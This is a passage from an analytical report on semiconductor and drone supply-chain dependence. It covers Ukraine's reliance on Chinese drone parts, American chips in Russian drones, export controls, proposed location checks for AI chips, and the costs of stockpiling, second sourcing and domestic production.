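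Simple chips are easier to replace. The STM32F103, a small European microcontroller, has a Chinese near-equivalent, the GD32F103, which many designers use instead. A Russian Geran-3 attack drone contained both, according to heise online's *Russian jet kamikaze drone with Raspberry Pi 4*.

### Ukraine's attempt to leave Chinese suppliers

Ukraine is probably the best test of how fast a country can stop buying Chinese drone parts. It has a strong motive, since China has close ties to Russia, and it needs an enormous number of drones. War on the Rocks cites an estimate that Ukraine aims to make more than seven million one-way attack drones in 2026.

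China's direct share of Ukraine's imported drone parts fell from almost 90 percent in early 2024 to 28 percent between January and August 2026, according to customs data in Kullab (2026), *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?*. The real fall is smaller, because many parts that customs recorded as Polish or Czech very likely came from Chinese factories and only passed through those countries.

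Nobody has published a figure for the rerouted parts. China's true share would be about 35 percent if a tenth of the imports from other countries were really Chinese, and 64 percent if half were. The customs data also leave out parts made inside Ukraine, so they can't show how much of a finished drone is Chinese. The drone maker Vyriy told Kullab that it bought nearly 90 percent of its components from China three years ago and now gets 70 to 80 percent from Ukraine. But Ukrainian motors still need imported magnets and copper, and Ukrainian batteries need imported cells.

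Thermal cameras are among the hardest parts to replace. Ukrainian companies design them but can't make the infrared sensors or the lenses, many of which use germanium, which China has in abundance. Andrii Taganskyi of the camera maker Odd Systems estimates that Europe produces about 600,000 thermal sensors a year and that Ukraine needs 4 million. Buying every European sensor would cover only 15 percent of Ukraine's needs. Taganskyi's company can replace most of a camera's parts, but "without this 5 percent, there is no camera", so the percentage of parts a company can replace is a poor measure of its independence.

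Oleksandr Yakovenko of the manufacturer TAF Industries estimates that switching entirely to Western parts could make drones up to 60 percent more expensive and cut output by roughly the same percentage. Suppose a company now makes 1,000 drones at $1,000 each. At $1,600 each, the same budget would cover 625, but a 60 percent cut in output would leave the company with only 400 drones and $360,000 unspent. On these figures, a shortage of parts would limit production more than a shortage of money, and more funding would help only if it led someone to build factories. These are one manufacturer's upper estimates, and the company has an interest in keeping its cheap suppliers, but other executives also told Kullab that they couldn't accept the trade-off.

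Governments have relaxed restrictions on where components come from, which are hard to maintain when the alternative is too few drones. In August 2026 Kyiv reportedly obtained a European Union exemption that lets it buy Chinese drone components, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026). Hood, in *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China*, describes it as a waiver of the EU's procurement rules.

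Besides improving security, buying from domestic suppliers has let Ukraine change parts faster. According to an analyst Kullab interviewed, local companies can redesign a part in days, while a change can take months to get through a foreign supply chain. This speed saves lives in a war, but it matters much less to an airliner manufacturer, which needs approval for each change anyway.

### What a cutoff looks like

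China's export controls have caused delays, raised prices and pushed Ukrainian buyers towards intermediaries in other countries, but they have not so far cut Ukraine off. The Chinese government says it opposes military use of civilian drones. Ukraine fears that China could tighten the controls further while Russia keeps its supply.

Chinese action against a single company can work faster. In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, the American drone maker, which then lost its battery supplier, though its processors were unaffected. Skydio told customers that it would ration them to one battery per drone and didn't expect new suppliers until the following spring.

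A shortage of very cheap chips can also halt vehicle production. In October 2025 China blocked exports from the Chinese operations of Nexperia, a Dutch-based maker of basic chips, after the Dutch government took control of the company. Honda and other car makers soon had to cut production. A car maker that had secured its supply of ML processors, but not of the small switches around them, would have been no better off.

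The damage from a cutoff depends partly on whether the buyer can use intermediaries. A wartime drone factory can accept motors of uncertain origin, test a few and replace the ones that fail. An avionics company can't easily do this because it needs documents that trace each chip to its maker. The same export ban might therefore raise a military drone maker's cost per part by 20 percent but stop a civil production line completely.

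### Western chips in Russian drones

American and European chips still reach Russia despite a ban. Their makers left the Russian market after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and now treat supply to Russia as illicit, The Kyiv Independent reports. Ukrainian investigators keep finding the chips in new Russian weapons.

American companies supply 75 percent of the chips in the onboard computer of Russia's new Geran-4 jet drone, according to Militarnyi's *Geran-4's On-Board Computer* (2026), an investigation by a Ukrainian military news site. Several outlets applied the figure to the whole drone when they reported it in October 2026. A specialist from a Ukrainian engineering regiment took apart wreckage found in the Poltava region. Somebody had scraped the markings off many of the processors, but investigators identified 105 components. At least 80 came from American companies, 61 of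 them from Texas Instruments and a company it had bought, according to InternetUA's *Американський слід у російських реактивних дронах* (2026). The controller contained no Russian parts, and some components carried 2026 manufacturing dates.

Ukraine's defence intelligence service found that most of the parts it identified in the whole Geran-4 drone were Chinese, including the engine and a satellite navigation receiver (Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Finds Extensive Western Components in Russian Geran-4 Drone*). The service's list comes from a release of 25 May (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's defence intelligence reveals Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 OWA UAV components*). So Russia, like Ukraine, depends on China for much of the airframe's equipment, but it still prefers American designs for much of the electronics.

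Other counts give similar American shares:

| What investigators examined | Parts counted | From US companies |
|---|---|---|
| More than 27 Russian weapons and other systems | 450 | About 70% |
| An upgraded Shahed drone | 97 foreign parts | 65 (67%) |
| Geran-4 onboard computer | 105 identified parts | At least 80 (76%) |
| Kometa navigation system | 37 foreign parts | 28 (76%) |

The first row comes from the British think tank RUSI, as reported in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Majority of components in weapons used by Russian army in Ukraine*. The Shahed figures are in UNITED24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech*. The figures for Kometa, which helps drones navigate through jamming, are in Militarnyi's *28 out of 37 Parts Made in USA* (2026). The counts treat a voltage regulator and a processor as equal, and they list each part under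 its company's nationality, though the factory may be in another country. Two of the counts include only foreign parts. Together, the counts are good evidence that American chips reach Russia, but weak evidence of how many drones Russia would lose without them.

Some of these chips run essential functions. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *UAV "GERAN-2" (Shahed-136) Ы-954* (2024) lists a Texas Instruments microcontroller in the flight controller. Russia's V2U attack drone uses an Nvidia Jetson Orin as its main computer, although most of its other parts are Chinese (Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*). The drone recognises targets in camera images and probably navigates by comparing the ground with stored pictures, which makes it less vulnerable to jamming. Investigators found the same kind of computer in a Shahed that Iran probably built (UNN's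 *Russia is modernizing Geran-2 drones using foreign components*).

Chip makers can do little about this by contract. When CNBC asked seven American companies about such cases, all condemned them, and AMD and Onsemi said they could act against customers who broke the rules. But a contract binds the first buyer, and the chips may change hands several times afterwards. UNITED24 Media's *What's Inside a Russian Drone?* describes Western chips that reached a Geran-2 through China. A distributor there can sell microcontrollers to anyone, and a microcontroller that costs a few dollars contains nothing that would let Texas Instruments track it.

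### Control after the sale

Governments control the first sale through export licences. In April 2025, for instance, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China, according to PolicyRisk. The H20 is for data centres, so the rule didn't directly affect drones or cars, but it showed buyers that the US government could stop sales of a chip they were planning to use.

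A government can also make a seller withhold updates. After the US put Huawei on its trade blacklist in May 2019, Google needed temporary licences to keep updating existing Huawei phones, and the last of these expired in August 2020. A landing computer would keep working without updates, but nobody could legally fix its known flaws. An airline might then have to choose between flying with those flaws and grounding the aircraft.

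Sellers of connected machines can sometimes switch them off. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol and shipped some of it to Chechnya, where the thieves found that somebody had locked it remotely. The lock helped the rightful owner in that case, but a government that could order one might use it against a paying customer.

Buyers don't always know that their systems are sending data to outside parties. Britain's navy took its K3 Scout surveillance drones offline after discovering that they were sending "heartbeat communications" to China, according to TechRadar's *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts*. A heartbeat is normally a short, regular message showing that a device is running. It can reveal when and roughly where the device is in use, but it isn't evidence that anyone in China could control the drones.

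### Location checks and Nvidia's alleged backdoors

Some American lawmakers want exported AI chips to report their location. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number to sign with its secret key, as in remote attestation, and also times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the message has to travel both ways, so a reply that arrives after t milliseconds proves that the chip is within 150t kilometres of the server, or 1,500 kilometres for a 10-millisecond reply.

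A smuggler can add a delay, but that only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and put it in a computer near the server. A slow network can make a chip that is where it should be fail the test, so a late reply is weak evidence of smuggling.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. The regulator cited the American proposals and claims by unnamed US experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking and disabling chips was already mature, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then argued in a blog post that chips shouldn't have kill switches either, comparing them to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake.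 He said hackers would find and use the kill switches.

Both sides had commercial or political reasons for their positions, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips and Nvidia wanted to keep selling there. No public evidence supports the allegation. But a Chinese buyer can't confirm Nvidia's denial by inspecting a chip of that size, just as an American buyer can't rule out a Trojan in a Chinese one. The dispute is much like the American case against foreign drones, with the roles reversed.

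Supporters of location checks can cite the Jetson in the V2U as a reason for them, and can answer Reber that a chip which only reports its position can't stop a vehicle. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre customers monitor their GPUs, including their location, and repeated that the hardware had no kill switch. Software that the owner chooses to install and can remove avoids most of the security objection, but it also loses most of its value against smugglers.

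Vendors face a hard choice when a vehicle's chip doesn't reply to a check. If the vendor lets the chip keep working, a smuggler only has to disconnect it, and attack drones usually fly without an internet connection anyway. If the vendor disables the chip, an ordinary vehicle could lose its computer after a long stay somewhere without coverage, or because an attacker jammed its connection. A careful design would at least never act on a failed check while the vehicle was moving. Such checks would not have affected most of the American parts in the Geran-4's computer, since at least 61 of the 80 were Texas Instruments or National Semiconductor components, mostly too simple to run one.

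US law already requires export licences, but by the end of 2025 Congress had not passed a bill that would add location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced that bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. It would require location verification in controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law and make exporters report diverted chips. The bill is aimed at the powerful chips used in data centres, so most processors for drones and cars would probably fall outside it. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification, but the plan was not binding.

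### What each remedy costs

A company that wants to depend less on one foreign processor has several options. The times below are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Time | Main cost | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | Weeks to months, if chips are available | Capital, and chips that may become obsolete | Supply after the stock runs out; flaws in the stored chips |
| Portable software | Months, or longer if certified | Engineering and repeated tests | Supply of hardware |
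| Second source | One to several years | New board or chip layout, tests and approval | Shared foundries, memory and materials |
| Domestic factory | Several years | Hundreds of millions of dollars for drone parts, tens of billions for advanced chips | Imported materials and, often, packaging |

A stockpile of processors should last as long as it takes to switch to a replacement. If a company builds 200 landing computers a year and needs three years to approve a replacement, it needs 600 processor modules, plus spares. At $1,500 each, the 600 modules cost $900,000. A car maker that uses a million $100 chips a year would have to spend $300 million on a three-year supply.

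Switching processors costs more per aircraft than per car because the cost is spread over fewer units. If adapting and approving a new processor costs $10 million, that adds $50,000 to each of 200 aircraft but only $10 to each of a million cars. An avionics company should therefore probably stock up early on the processors it already uses, while a car maker has a better case for qualifying a second chip. Buying early from an authorised seller also helps the avionics company avoid brokers later.

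Stored chips lose value quickly in fast-moving markets. Nvidia (2025) lists a car computer from 2021 that performs 254 trillion operations per second and one from 2024 that performs 1,000 trillion. A car maker with a five-year stock of the older chip might be unable to run its newest neural network. Mobileye warns investors about the same risk and about the capital that large inventories tie up. An old chip is less of a drawback for an aircraft with a fixed design, as long as someone still maintains the chip's drivers.

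Portable software makes a switch faster. Developers can save a trained network in an open format such as ONNX, compile it for two processors, and run the same stored images on both. They then check that the outputs agree within a set tolerance and that the slower chip still meets its deadlines. Most of the difficulty is in rewriting code written for one maker's chips, such as CUDA code for Nvidia's. A company that already flies two dissimilar processors for safety has done much of this work. It should keep testing both versions, because a backup that nobody has run for three years will probably fail when needed.

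None of this produces any chips, and a second processor may come from the same foundry as the first. If the landing computer can use either a Jetson Thor or a Qualcomm chip, the company is protected against a dispute with Nvidia but not against an earthquake in Taiwan. Pairing a TSMC chip with a Samsung one would protect it better. Similarly, Russia uses either of two Chinese copies of the same German engine in one version of the Geran (CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*), which protects it if one factory fails but not if Beijing cuts off both.

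Domestic production has worked best for parts that don't need an advanced chip factory. After the Pentagon stopped buying drones with Chinese flight controllers and software in 2020, a strong group of American suppliers emerged, and War on the Rocks counted 17 in June 2026. Many vouch for their own compliance with the purchasing rules, and most of their computers still contain an Nvidia or Qualcomm chipset. In August 2026 the Pentagon conditionally committed up to $820 million to help Performance Drone Works expand drone parts production in Alabama. According to TechRadar, the money is meant for propulsion, power controls and vision systems, so it would reduce dependence on China far more than dependence on Taiwan.

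Advanced chip factories take longer and cost much more. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. By then it planned to spend more than $65 billion on three factories at the site. It initially had to send many of the finished wafers to Taiwan for packaging, so a chip made in Arizona could still depend on a port in Taiwan staying open.
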